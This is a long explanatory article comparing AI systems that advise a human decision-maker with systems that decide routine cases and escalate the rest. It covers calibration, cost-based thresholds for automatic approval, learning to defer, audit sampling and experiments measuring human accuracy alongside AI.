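# Choosing between AI that advises a human decision-maker and AI that decides routine cases and escalates the rest

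## The two designs and how they differ

Many organizations make the same kind of decision hundreds or thousands of times a day, such as whether to pay a refund, whether a scan looks normal, or whether a card payment is fraudulent. The artificial intelligence (AI) they use for this work is usually a statistical model that has learned from past cases and scores each new one. They mostly choose between two designs. In the *co-pilot design*, the AI gives a recommendation or score on each case and a person makes every decision. In *automation with escalation*, the AI decides the cases that meet a set condition, usually high confidence, and passes the rest to a person.

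Both designs count as automation in the ordinary engineering sense. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines the word as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. A co-pilot takes over reading and scoring the file, and escalation also takes over some of the deciding. Either design can use the same model with the same accuracy, so they differ in what happens after the model produces its score.

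### One refund and one scan

A customer asks for an $85 refund on a jacket that she says arrived torn, and she attaches a photograph. Under the co-pilot design, the software gathers her order history, the courier's record and the photograph, and shows them to an agent with "pay: 99%", the AI's estimate of the chance that paying is right. The agent reads as much of the file as he likes and presses "pay" or "refuse". He is the first person who could catch an error, and nearly the last who could catch a wrong payment, because a customer who receives money the company did not owe her has no reason to report it. A wrong refusal can still be caught if the customer complains.

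Under automation with escalation, the software collects the same file and computes the same 99%. The desk has set an *automatic-approval threshold* of 2%, which means that no person reviews a case if its estimated risk of error is below 2%. The right threshold depends on what a wrong payment costs compared with a review. The risk here is 1%, so the software pays and no agent opens the file. If the photograph had been blurred and the estimate had been 88%, the request would have gone into an agent's queue. It would then look much like a co-pilot case, except that the agent would know something about it was doubtful. The desk decides separately whether to show him the AI's score, and might hide it so that he forms his own view.

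Suppose a woman has a routine mammogram. In a clinic with a co-pilot, a radiologist views the images along with the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas, then decides whether to call her back for more tests. In a clinic with escalation, the software sends a "normal result" letter to women with the lowest scores, and radiologists read the other scans. If the AI misses a cancer on a scan that no radiologist opened, the next chance to catch it is when symptoms appear or at the next screening, perhaps two or three years later.

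The designs also give staff different work. The agent in the co-pilot design sees every request, and most are plainly fine, so he agrees with the machine hundreds of times in a row. This can lead to *automation complacency*, in which the person meant to watch an automated system checks it less, typically because it is usually right. It can also lead to *automation bias*, which means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. So although a person decides every case, the decisions may not fully reflect that person's own judgment. The agent in the escalation design sees fewer files, and they are harder.

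### Forms in between

Many workable systems are neither of these. In *one-sided automation*, the AI is allowed to decide only one outcome on its own. For example, the refund software can approve a refund but not refuse one, or the clinic's software can clear a scan but not recall a patient. The escalating clinic described above works this way.

An AI can also serve as a second reader. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently and send disagreements to a third reader or a panel. The AI can replace one of the two radiologists. A person still reads every scan, and if she records her opinion before seeing the AI's result, the result cannot influence it. Similarly, at the refund desk, an agent decides first, then software compares its result with the agent's and sends mismatches to a supervisor. In this role, the AI can delay a human decision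 but cannot issue one itself. However, when the radiologist and the AI both miss a cancer, only one person has read the scan instead of two.

A similar design uses AI to set how many people review each case. Suppose the clinic has each of 1,000 scans read twice, for a total of 2,000 readings. If the AI assigns the 900 lowest-scoring scans to one radiologist each and the other 100 to two, the total falls to 1,100 readings, 45% fewer, and a radiologist still reads every scan.

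Some systems decide automatically but let a person veto the decision afterward. For example, the software approves a refund, the money leaves a day later, and in between a supervisor can review the list and stop any payment. On an organization chart this resembles the co-pilot design, because a person has the last word on every case. But when the supervisor is busy, the payment goes through by default, whereas in the co-pilot design it would wait for approval.

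### Calibration and the kinds of error

Every form that sorts cases by confidence needs *calibrated* confidence figures. Figures are calibrated when they match how often the predictions turn out right, so about 90% of the cases given a probability of 90% should turn out as predicted. If the refund software marks 200 requests as 90% likely to be valid, about 180 of them should be valid. If only 150 are, the software is overconfident, and a threshold based on its figures will let through more errors than the desk intended.

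Escalation requires scores that are calibrated and also spread out. If 900 of every 1,000 requests are valid, software that labels every request "90% valid" is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give the desk no way to tell one request from another.

Suppose the scores are good on both counts. An invented day at the refund desk might then look like this:

| | Valid requests | Requests the desk should refuse | Total |
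|---|---|---|---|
| AI pays on its own | 693 | 7 | 700 |
| AI passes to an agent | 207 | 93 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The *escalation rate*, the share of cases that the AI passes to a person, is 300 in 1,000, or 30%. The *miss rate* is the share of cases needing to be stopped or flagged that got through, which is 7 of 100, or 7%. A *false alarm* is a valid case that the AI flags, as it does with 207 of the 900 valid requests, or 23%. Here a false alarm makes a customer wait and takes up a few minutes of an agent's time, while in a clinic that acts on the flag, it means that a healthy woman is recalled.

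These figures cover only the AI's sorting, so even a correct vendor figure for the software may be a poor guide to how the whole desk performs. If the agents catch 80 of the 93 bad requests in their queue, another 13 slip through and the whole system's miss rate is 20%.

The miss rate can differ widely from the error rate among automatic decisions, though the two are easily confused. At the refund desk, the error rate among automatic decisions is 7 of 700, or 1%. The gap is wider in screening, where the disease is rare. Suppose 6 of 1,000 scans show cancer, and an AI flags 100 scans, including 5 of those 6, and clears the other 900. It is right about 899 of the 900 scans it clears, or 99.9%. But it has also missed one cancer in six, which is the more useful figure for a buyer.

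Nobody at the refund desk knows about the 7 wrong payments because nobody opened those files. The desk can measure the error rate by having people check an *audit sample*, a random selection of automatically decided cases. If it checks 70 of the 700 cases each day, after 20 working days it will have checked 1,400 files and should have found about 14 wrong payments. That gives an estimated error rate of 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.5% to 1.7%. The selection has to be random because complaints would reveal almost none of these errors. The checkers should also judge each file without seeing the AI's answer, because seeing it would introduce the same complacency the audit is meant to avoid.

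### Stakes, and why volume is a separate matter

"High-stakes" covers several quantities. The most obvious is the harm from one error, which could be an $85 loss on the jacket or a cancer that a doctor finds two years later than she could have.

A large loss can be easier to reverse than a small one. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) describes flash crashes in which high-frequency trading algorithms caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage. The $85 loss is far smaller but in practice more permanent, because someone has to find an error before it can be undone. At the clinic, a false recall is discovered within weeks, when further tests turn out clear, but a missed cancer remains undetected.

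It also matters who bears the cost of an error. The company loses money on wrong payments, but customers lose money on wrong refusals, so a company that tolerates 1% wrong refusals is letting its customers bear the losses. The two kinds of error also seldom cost the same amount, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to where an AI may act alone.

One-sided automation uses this asymmetry, but the automated outcome is not always the one whose errors do less harm. The refund desk automates payment, where errors cost less and fall on the company. The clinic automates the "normal" letter because most scans are normal and take up most of the reading time, even though a wrong "normal" is the more serious mistake. Automating only one outcome therefore does not by itself make a system safe, and a clinic that automates the "normal" letter needs a much stricter threshold than a shop that automates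 payment.

Volume is a separate factor that affects how much time review takes. Reviewing 1,000 requests a day at three minutes each takes 50 hours of agents' time, and reviewing 300 harder ones at five minutes each takes 25. Volume doesn't change how much harm any one error does. A spam filter has high volume and low stakes, a transplant committee has few cases and very high stakes, and a national screening programme has high volume and high stakes. The screening programme's workload is a reason to want automation, but it isn't evidence that automation is safe.

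Volume does affect the choice in other ways. A flaw in the model repeats across every case it touches, so total harm grows with the number of cases. But a busy desk can measure its error rate quickly, while one with 20 requests a day would need 70 days to check the 1,400 files in the example above, even if it checked every one. AI can also create volume, so a co-pilot design that looked affordable one year may not be the next. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column published in The Straits Times, describes AI agents that speed up office work which people must still direct and review. It cites an eight-month study at a US technology company, where productivity surged alongside fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions.

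### Where the distinction comes from

The argument about how to divide work between people and machines began in aviation. In 1951, ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, wrote a research plan for American air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) described four possible systems: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control in which people perform certain critical functions, and control by people helped by better computers and displays. The last is recognizably the co-pilot design. The third is closest to escalation, but it divides the work by function rather than by case.

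To help with the choice, Fitts and colleagues drew up a list that engineers still cite. They thought people were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They considered machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing routine work, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* calls the list obviously out of date, since sensors and computers now outperform people in several categories. Fitts and colleagues had warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build.

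Their remarks on monitoring have held up better. They judged that watching an automatic system is one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert, and that nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. They proposed the reverse arrangement, in which machines monitor people and block actions such as assigning two aircraft to the same space. The AI second reader descends from that idea. They presented the claim about poor monitoring as a hypothesis that still needed testing at work, and the foreword to their report anticipated disagreement over it. Three decades later, the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described automation as creating more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

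The warning applies only partly to refunds and scans. An air traffic monitor has to step into a situation already in motion, whereas an escalated refund arrives with its whole file and can wait. The warning applies much more to the veto form, where a supervisor watches a stream of decisions that are nearly all correct.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the wording that later became standard, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person. They meant the scale to counter the popular view that a system is either automated or not, and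 according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction* they never intended it to guide designers.

The co-pilot design sits at level 4 or 5, and the one-day hold on refunds at level 6. Automation with escalation runs at level 7 or higher for the 700 requests that the AI pays and at level 4 or lower for the 300 that it passes to a person. The AI's own confidence determines which requests get which treatment, so calibration matters much more in this design than in the co-pilot design.

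A single number per system also hides differences between stages of the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lets the level of automation vary across four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. At the refund desk, both designs automate the first two stages heavily, and in both the software issues the refund at the end. They differ at the deciding stage. The paper also stresses that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. The agent whose queue no longer includes the 700 easy files is a fair example.

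Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to placing human control and computer automation at opposite ends of one line, because that implies that more of one means less of the other. He puts them on separate axes and argues that good designs often score high on both. This seems right for a system as a whole. A refund desk can automate many payments and still give its supervisors a good deal of control, if they can move the threshold, read a log of every automatic payment and switch off automatic payment for one product line. The trade-off remains for the single $85 request, which either a human agent or the software must decide.

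## How a threshold for automatic approval is calculated

The refund desk described above paid a claim automatically if the estimated risk of error was below 2%, an example figure. A desk can calculate its own threshold from the costs of errors and reviews. The usual starting point is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to answer.

### Chow's reject rule

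If software decides a case alone, the expected cost is the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of an error. Chow's rule compares this with the fixed cost of having a person review the case, and the software should pass on any case where deciding alone would cost at least as much on average. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarizes the rule for a system where an error costs 1 and deferring costs c, which should answer only if its confidence is above 1 − c. The threshold for the risk of error is therefore the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $4 and a wrong payment costs $100, the software should approve any payment with less than a 4% risk of being wrong.

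The rule also covers software that may answer either "yes" or "no". *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where c is 0.2. The software answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and refers everything in between. Cases at 88% and 96% get the same answer, so the probabilities have to be accurate mainly near 20% and 80%, which is easier to achieve than accuracy everywhere.

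### Allowing for a reviewer who makes mistakes

Chow's fixed fee leaves out the cost of reviewers' mistakes, which include approving bad claims and refusing good ones. The version below adds that cost. All its inputs are invented, both for the refund and for a high-stakes case such as a large payment to a new supplier.

| Symbol | Meaning | Refund | High-stakes case |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that approval is wrong | varies by case | varies by case |
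| L | Cost of a wrong approval | $100 | $100,000 |
| c | Cost of one review | $4 | $50 |
| m | Share of bad cases that the reviewer misses | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| f | Share of good cases that the reviewer wrongly refuses | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| G | Cost of a wrong refusal | $20 | $2,000 |
| | **Resulting threshold** | **about 6.2%** | **about 0.19%** |

Automatic approval costs pL per case on average. A review costs c every time. On top of that, a fraction p of the cases are bad and the reviewer misses a share m of them, which adds pmL. The remaining 1 − p are good and the reviewer refuses a share f of them, which adds (1 − p)fG. Automatic approval is therefore cheaper when

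pL < c + pmL + (1 − p)fG

and moving the terms with p to one side gives

p < (c + fG) / (L(1 − m) + fG)

With a perfect reviewer, m and f are zero and the threshold is c/L, as in Chow's rule. The threshold for the refund is 5/81, or about 6.2%, so the desk's 2% was stricter than necessary at these prices. The threshold for the high-stakes case is 150/80,100, or about 0.19%, compared with 0.05% if the reviewer were perfect. Most of that difference comes from wrong refusals, which cost an average of $100 per good case reviewed, twice the price of the review.

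A worse reviewer raises the threshold, because a review that catches little isn't worth paying for. If the refund reviewer misses half of the bad claims, the threshold rises to 9.8%, and if he misses 80%, it rises to 24%. A desk that gets such a result should probably try to fix the review before it automates more. The threshold also depends on the size of the refund. With the other inputs unchanged, it is about 29% for a $20 refund and 0.6% for a $1,000 one, so a desk with a single threshold for all refunds will review too many small ones and too few large ones.

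The formula can produce unfair thresholds if its costs understate what the customer loses. With the refund figures, the same comparison gives a threshold of 38% for automatic *refusal*, so the software would refuse a customer who had a 60% chance of being in the right. The threshold is this low because G is $20, which may be roughly what a wrong refusal costs the company in complaints and lost business, but is much less than the customer loses. If G is $100, the refusal threshold rises to 79%.

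Few organizations know their own m and f. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a similar cost function and recommends that organizations report both how often reviewers accept the machine's errors (m) and how often they "correct" outputs that were right (f). The paper is theoretical and measures neither. The review cost c is easier to find and can be a large share of running costs, though the evidence here is second-hand and covers a single system. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times column by a software executive, cites a McKinsey figure that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent.

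### Comparing whole designs on 1,000 cases

The threshold applies to one case at a time. To compare designs, suppose 1,000 cases arrive, of which 900 have a 1% risk of being bad and 100 have a 20% risk. On average, 9 of the 900 and 20 of the 100 are bad, for a total of 29. The costs are the illustrative ones above.

| Design | Refunds | High-stakes cases |
|---|---|---|
| People review all 1,000 | $5,551 | $727,100 |
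| AI approves the 900, people review the 100 | $1,780 | $1,313,000 |
| AI approves all 1,000 | $2,900 | $2,900,000 |

Reviewing every refund claim costs $4,000 in reviewers' time, $580 in bad claims they miss and $971 in good claims they refuse, for a total of $5,551. With escalation, the software approves 9 bad claims, which costs $900. The 100 claims sent to reviewers cost $400 in their time, $400 in bad claims they miss and $80 in good claims they refuse, which brings the total to $1,780. Even approving every claim without review would cost less than reviewing them all.

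In the high-stakes case, reviewing everything costs $50,000, far less than the $900,000 that the 9 bad cases in the large group cost if nobody reviews them. Reviewers would catch about 7 of the 9. The thresholds lead to the same conclusion, because a 1% risk is well below 6.2% and well above 0.19%. A model that sorted the cases better could change this. If it could pick out 500 cases with a true risk of 0.1%, approving those automatically would save about $70 each.

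The high-stakes ranking also assumes that reviewers are equally careful with 1,000 cases and with 100. If reviewing all 1,000, most of which are fine, raises their miss rate above about 0.40, while the rate in the short queue stays at 0.2, escalation ranks above full review. The experiments on complacency bear on whether attention falls that far.

That reversal comes mostly from the hard cases. If reviewers grew careless only about the 900 easy cases and still caught 80% of the bad ones among the 100 hard cases, they would have to miss more than 85% of the bad easy cases before escalation became the better choice. So when the stakes are high, an organization might do best to have people review every case but put the riskiest in a separate queue, provided the separation keeps reviewers alert to them.

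### When the reviewer is better at some cases than others

The formula assumes the same miss rate for every case, which is rarely true. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of melanoma-detection software that does badly on a type without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the software would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting that type, the software should decide despite its low confidence.

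They called their solution *learning to defer*. The developer trains the software to minimize the errors of the whole system, including the human's errors on the cases passed to her. Chow's setup is a special case in which the human's expected loss is the same on every case. In their experiments, deferring models made the combined system more accurate, fairer between groups, or both, even when the decision-makers were inconsistent or biased, but these decision-makers were simulated on partly synthetic data.

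Mozannar and Sontag showed that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer to the human whenever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the model has a 70% chance of being right and the reviewer gets 80% of such cases right, the reviewer should decide. If the model's chance is 90% instead, the model should decide. To teach a model this rule, they add "defer" to its possible answers and reward that answer in training on the cases the human got right.

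The model and the routing rule are trained together, because a model trained alone may fit cases that are better left to the human at the expense of the others. Suppose the cases fall into two groups and the human is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained on all the cases may fit neither group well. If it is trained with the routing rule, it can leave the larger group to the human and fit the smaller one. A model flexible enough to fit both groups gains less from joint training. The method needs records of people's decisions on many cases whose right answer is known, and those records may go out of date when the staff changes. Madras and colleagues are more optimistic about staff changes, because they think people's errors have enough in common for a model to carry over from one reviewer to another.

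An organization can get some of the benefit without training everything together. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) first trained a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They then trained two separate models, one to predict the first model's errors and the other to predict doctors' errors. They ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions, gave the AI those where its predicted advantage was greatest, and divided the doctors' time among the rest. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%, the AI's was 4%, and the combination's was about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from using the doctors' freed time for second and third opinions on the harder images.

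The 3.5% figure is slightly optimistic because it comes from the best of the possible splits. The doctors' opinions came from records, so nobody tested how doctors would behave with a queue of only hard images. Still, the result is good evidence that an AI with a lower average error rate than the doctors shouldn't necessarily decide every case, since the doctors were more reliable than the AI on about 5% of the images. Raghu and colleagues also found large groups of images on which the AI made no errors. These covered 35% of the images when they sorted by the AI's own uncertainty and 44% when they also used predicted human error.

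In these methods the software chooses which cases to hand over. If people choose instead, they often can't tell the cases apart. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who hands tasks to an AI agent. She sees some features of each task and the agent sees others, so she has to decide for a whole category at once, such as "personal travel" or "business travel".

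Their worked example has 16 equally likely situations in a grid. The person can see only the row, the machine can see only the column, and they try to give the correct number for each situation. In one row the correct number is always 40, so the person handles it perfectly and never delegates it. A machine built to do well on the whole grid skews its answers for the other rows to allow for that one, and the team's average squared error is 54.5. A machine built only for the other three rows reduces this to about 5.3, even though it would do worse than the first machine if it handled the whole grid alone.

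A company should test an AI on the cases it will decide, since the model with the best overall accuracy may be the wrong one to buy. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best model for this purpose is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large instance efficiently. They also assume that the user knows whether she or the model does better in each category, though real users may not.

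### Effort and authority

How authority is divided between a person and an AI also affects how hard reviewers choose to work. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organization that can give either one the final say. The AI's choices may match the organization's interests more closely, but the organization also has to motivate the person to find out which option is best. When it wants that effort, it is more likely to give the person authority. It also invests less in making the AI reliable and may accept a biased one, presumably because a person who can't rely on the AI has more reason to work out the best option.

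The cost formula leaves out this argument for the co-pilot design, but the argument applies only if the reviewer actually investigates. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that she might not, because overriding the AI takes effort and she may rationally accept its answer even when her own would be more accurate. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions.

According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), if reviewers are paid only for accuracy, the cost of getting them to check at all grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose the reviewer values the effort of checking a case properly at $1, and checking always reveals any error. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking changes the result in one case in ten, so the reviewer has to be paid $10 more for a correct result than for an incorrect one. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the difference has to be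 $100. An organization that wants reviewers to properly check a very accurate AI therefore has to reward something other than the final result.

### What makes a threshold fail

*Poor calibration* does the most obvious damage. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's rule assumes known probabilities, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that it performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Suppose the refund desk estimates a 5% risk for a group of claims whose true risk is 15%. It pays them automatically and loses an average of $15 on each, when reviewing them would have cost $7.85 each. An estimate of 1% for a true risk of 5% would do no harm, since both are below the 6.2% threshold.

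Language models are a difficult case because they will state a confidence figure when asked, but the figure is often poor. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), by Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC, tested two recent models that read fields such as amounts and dates from invoices and order forms. It measured how well each confidence signal separated right readings from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right reading scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.55 and 0.74, and it was often close to its maximum regardless of the reading.

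Asking the model five times and counting how often its answers agreed did no better. This method catches only random errors, and many of the errors were systematic, meaning the model gave the same wrong value every time. These *confident errors* are the most dangerous kind for any threshold because they look just like the cases it is meant to approve.

Jin and colleagues got much better results from outside evidence than from the models' own signals. They checked whether the text was legible, whether the value sat where that field usually appears on similar documents, whether the amounts added up, and whether a second model read the same value. A combined score from these checks reached 0.91 or higher. With errors limited to 10% of approved fields, the combined score allowed automatic approval of 49% to 72% of fields, compared with 0.1% to 7.0% for the models' own signals. The documents came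 from public collections, and a 10% error limit seems very loose for a bank, given that Jin and colleagues call a single wrongly approved account number a critical error.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable test on content moderation, where software judges whether a post breaks a platform's rules. The test used about 900 judgments by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong. The reported cost was $127 with no escalation, $132 with the best rule based on the probabilities gpt-4o-mini gave its possible answers, and $38 with a separate small model trained to predict errors.

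The $38 figure greatly overstates the saving. The formula charges for every missed error and also subtracts the avoided loss for every caught one, so it counts each catch twice. If each catch is counted once, the trained predictor costs roughly $120 and the raw-probability rule more than $200. A review was priced at about 64% of the cost of an error, so by Chow's rule escalation saves money only for cases with more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Roughly two-thirds of the cases that the trained predictor escalated were wrong, against about a third for the raw-probability rule. The predictor is far better at sorting cases, but at those prices escalation barely saves money even with the predictor, and the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error.

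Bachar and colleagues also found that asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident without making their confidence more accurate. Stated confidence was still useful, since removing it from the trained predictor raised costs by about 5 to 15%. Both teams mostly tested small or older models, so their exact figures may not hold for the strongest current ones.

*Changed inputs* can make a threshold wrong even if it was right when the desk set it. A new kind of fraud may look nothing like the old cases, and evidence about it arrives late, through disputes and investigations. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that past audits can't by themselves guarantee today's error rate. Any record of the past is consistent with today's unchecked approvals being all correct or all wrong, so the organization must make an assumption about how fast the risk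 can change.

Deng makes that assumption explicit by setting a maximum rate of change and multiplying it by the average age of the evidence. Suppose a desk will accept a 1% error rate and assumes that the rate can rise by 0.1 percentage points a week. If its audits are six weeks old on average, the rate could have risen by 0.6 points since then, so the audits have to support a rate of 0.4% or lower. If they are ten weeks old, no result is good enough and the desk has to go back to reviewing cases. Nobody can observe the rate of change in advance, but an organization that leaves it out is in effect assuming that it is zero.

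Missing outcomes are a related problem. A lender learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have repaid. It can therefore find out that it approves too freely but not that it refuses too often, and a model retrained on its records will have the same gap. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because the lender's decisions determine which outcomes it sees.

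*Limited reviewer capacity* changes the threshold even when every probability is right. If the refund desk can't keep up with all the claims above 6.2%, it can let the queue grow, hurry the reviewers and probably miss more, or raise the threshold. Raising it to 10% is equivalent to assuming a review costs $7.10 instead of $4, so hiring more reviewers is worthwhile if they cost less than $7.10 a case.

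### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

Several methods now set a threshold from checked cases, without assuming that the AI's scores are true probabilities. Jin and colleagues use one called Learn-Then-Test. The desk starts with cases that people have checked and that were not used to train the model. For each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the cases the software would have approved, and calculates the highest true error rate that is plausible given that count. It discards every threshold where this upper figure, corrected for having tried many thresholds, exceeds its error limit. Of the thresholds that remain, it uses the one that automates the most cases.

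The guarantee then holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Poor scores leave little to automate, which is why so few fields in the OCBC test could be approved automatically using the models' own signals.

Buyers should check which risk a guarantee limits. *CRC-Router* (2026), a method for medical findings, limits the chance that a finding is both accepted and wrong, which can be much lower than the error rate among accepted findings. If an AI accepts 10 findings out of 1,000 and gets 5 of them wrong, only 0.5% of all findings are accepted and wrong, but half of the accepted findings are wrong. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes the total risk from all the decisions a system makes from the risk per decision. A hospital trying to limit total harm might want a guarantee on total risk, while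 a patient whose scan no doctor will read would care more about the risk per decision.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) provides no guarantee for the cases that the system passes on, so the organization still needs to measure the reviewers' own error rate. The guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the checked ones, and a new kind of fraud breaks that assumption. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which uses such methods to decide when to trust an AI's judgment, warns against treating the guarantees as proof of correctness. They limit only an average, and the organization still has to choose the limit, so they don't replace the cost calculation.

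### Testing a threshold with audit samples

Once the system is running, an audit of randomly sampled cases is the most direct test, because it can find errors that received high confidence scores and that customers didn't report. The lower the error rate the organization wants to show, the larger the sample it needs. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The chance of drawing 3,000 random cases without finding an error is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So if 3,000 audited cases contain no errors, the organization can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, when an audit finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases, which is known as the *rule of three*.

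An error-free sample of 300 cases supports an error rate below 1%, and the high-stakes threshold of 0.19% would need about 1,600 error-free cases. To support a rate of 1 in 1,000, an audit needs about 4,700 cases if it finds one error and about 6,300 if it finds two. Raghu and colleagues found no errors in some groups of eye scans, but if such a group held 600 images, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.5%.

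A low overall error rate can hide a badly placed threshold. Suppose the refund software approves 1,000 claims, of which 950 have a true risk of 0.5% and 50, just under the threshold, have a true risk of 15%. The overall error rate is about 1.2%, which looks fine, but people should have reviewed those 50. An audit that draws extra cases from just below the threshold would find them sooner, though the desk would need to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about studies where an AI rates every item and people rate only some. Such studies are more efficient if people rate more of the items where the AI's ratings are hard to predict.

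Auditors also make mistakes. If they miss 20% of the errors they look at, finding none in 3,000 cases supports a maximum error rate of about 1 in 800, rather than 1 in 1,000. Having several people check each case helps, though using three triples the work. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a majority vote of three trained moderators scored about 3 points higher than a single moderator on a 100-point measure that combines missed violations and false alarms.

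Audits take up staff time that automation is meant to save. Deng simulated audits on three public sets of financial transactions, assuming that the risk didn't change over time. On a set of cryptocurrency transactions, the system decided 81.3% of cases automatically, but people still reviewed 43.1% of all cases, and more than half of their reviews were audits. On a set of online payments, the system automated 84.4% of cases and people reviewed 24.1%. Auditing less doesn't always reduce the work, because it then takes longer to gather enough evidence to automate anything, and people review every case in the meantime.

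## Experiments that compare the designs directly

The cost formula depends on how often reviewers are right, which can change once they see the AI's answer. Two experiments by the MIT economist Nikhil Agarwal and his co-authors measured what people do with an AI's predictions. In one, members of the public checked facts, and in the other, radiologists read chest X-rays. The results of both favour dividing the cases between people and the AI over having people decide every case with its help.

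### How a person's accuracy changes with the AI's confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reduces the choice of design to one measurable function, V(x). A calibrated AI estimates the probability x that a statement is true. A person sees x, checks the statement as much as she likes, and answers "true" or "false". V(x) is the probability that she is right. Because V(x) already reflects how she uses the estimate, the designer doesn't have to know whether she trusts it, ignores it or makes less effort because of it.

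If the AI decided alone, it would answer "true" above 50% and "false" below, and be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At 10%, for example, it would answer "false" and be right nine times in ten. Automation is therefore more accurate wherever V(x) is below the larger of x and 1 − x. A person who weighed the evidence correctly would be at least as accurate as the AI, because she would depart from its answer only when her own evidence was strong enough to improve on it. Where V(x) is lower, people are failing to follow the AI when they should.

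To measure V(x), the researchers recruited 1,501 American adults online and had each judge whether 30 statements were true. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and 65.4% of them were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access. The researchers calibrated its scores using the share of statements at each score level that were true. Participants saw the resulting probability and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of the probabilities they reported.

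| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of people who see the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were much more accurate than the AI when it was unsure and somewhat less accurate when it was sure. These differences nearly cancelled out overall: people got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI every time. The most accurate policy is automation with escalation, in which the AI decides every statement below about 33% or above about 69%, the points where the two accuracy lines cross, and people decide the rest.

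### Testing the predictions

V(x) also predicts the accuracy of untested policies, provided that people respond to a given probability in the same way under every policy. For example, a person who sees "57%" must be equally accurate whether that is the AI's figure for this statement or the average for everything in her queue. This is a strong assumption, so the researchers tested it by having new participants each judge eight statements under each of five policies, in random order, for 80,000 observations in all.

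| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation, with the AI's probability shown | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Escalation, with the probability hidden | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Co-pilot, with the exact probability shown | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Co-pilot, with one of three levels shown | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
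| AI without people | 73.3% | – | none |

The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw. Escalation with the probability shown was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the co-pilot design, which means about 9% fewer errors, and it took less than half the human time. The co-pilot design was about a point less accurate than the AI alone, even though people spent 45 seconds on each statement. Escalation, where people saw only the uncertain statements, was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone.

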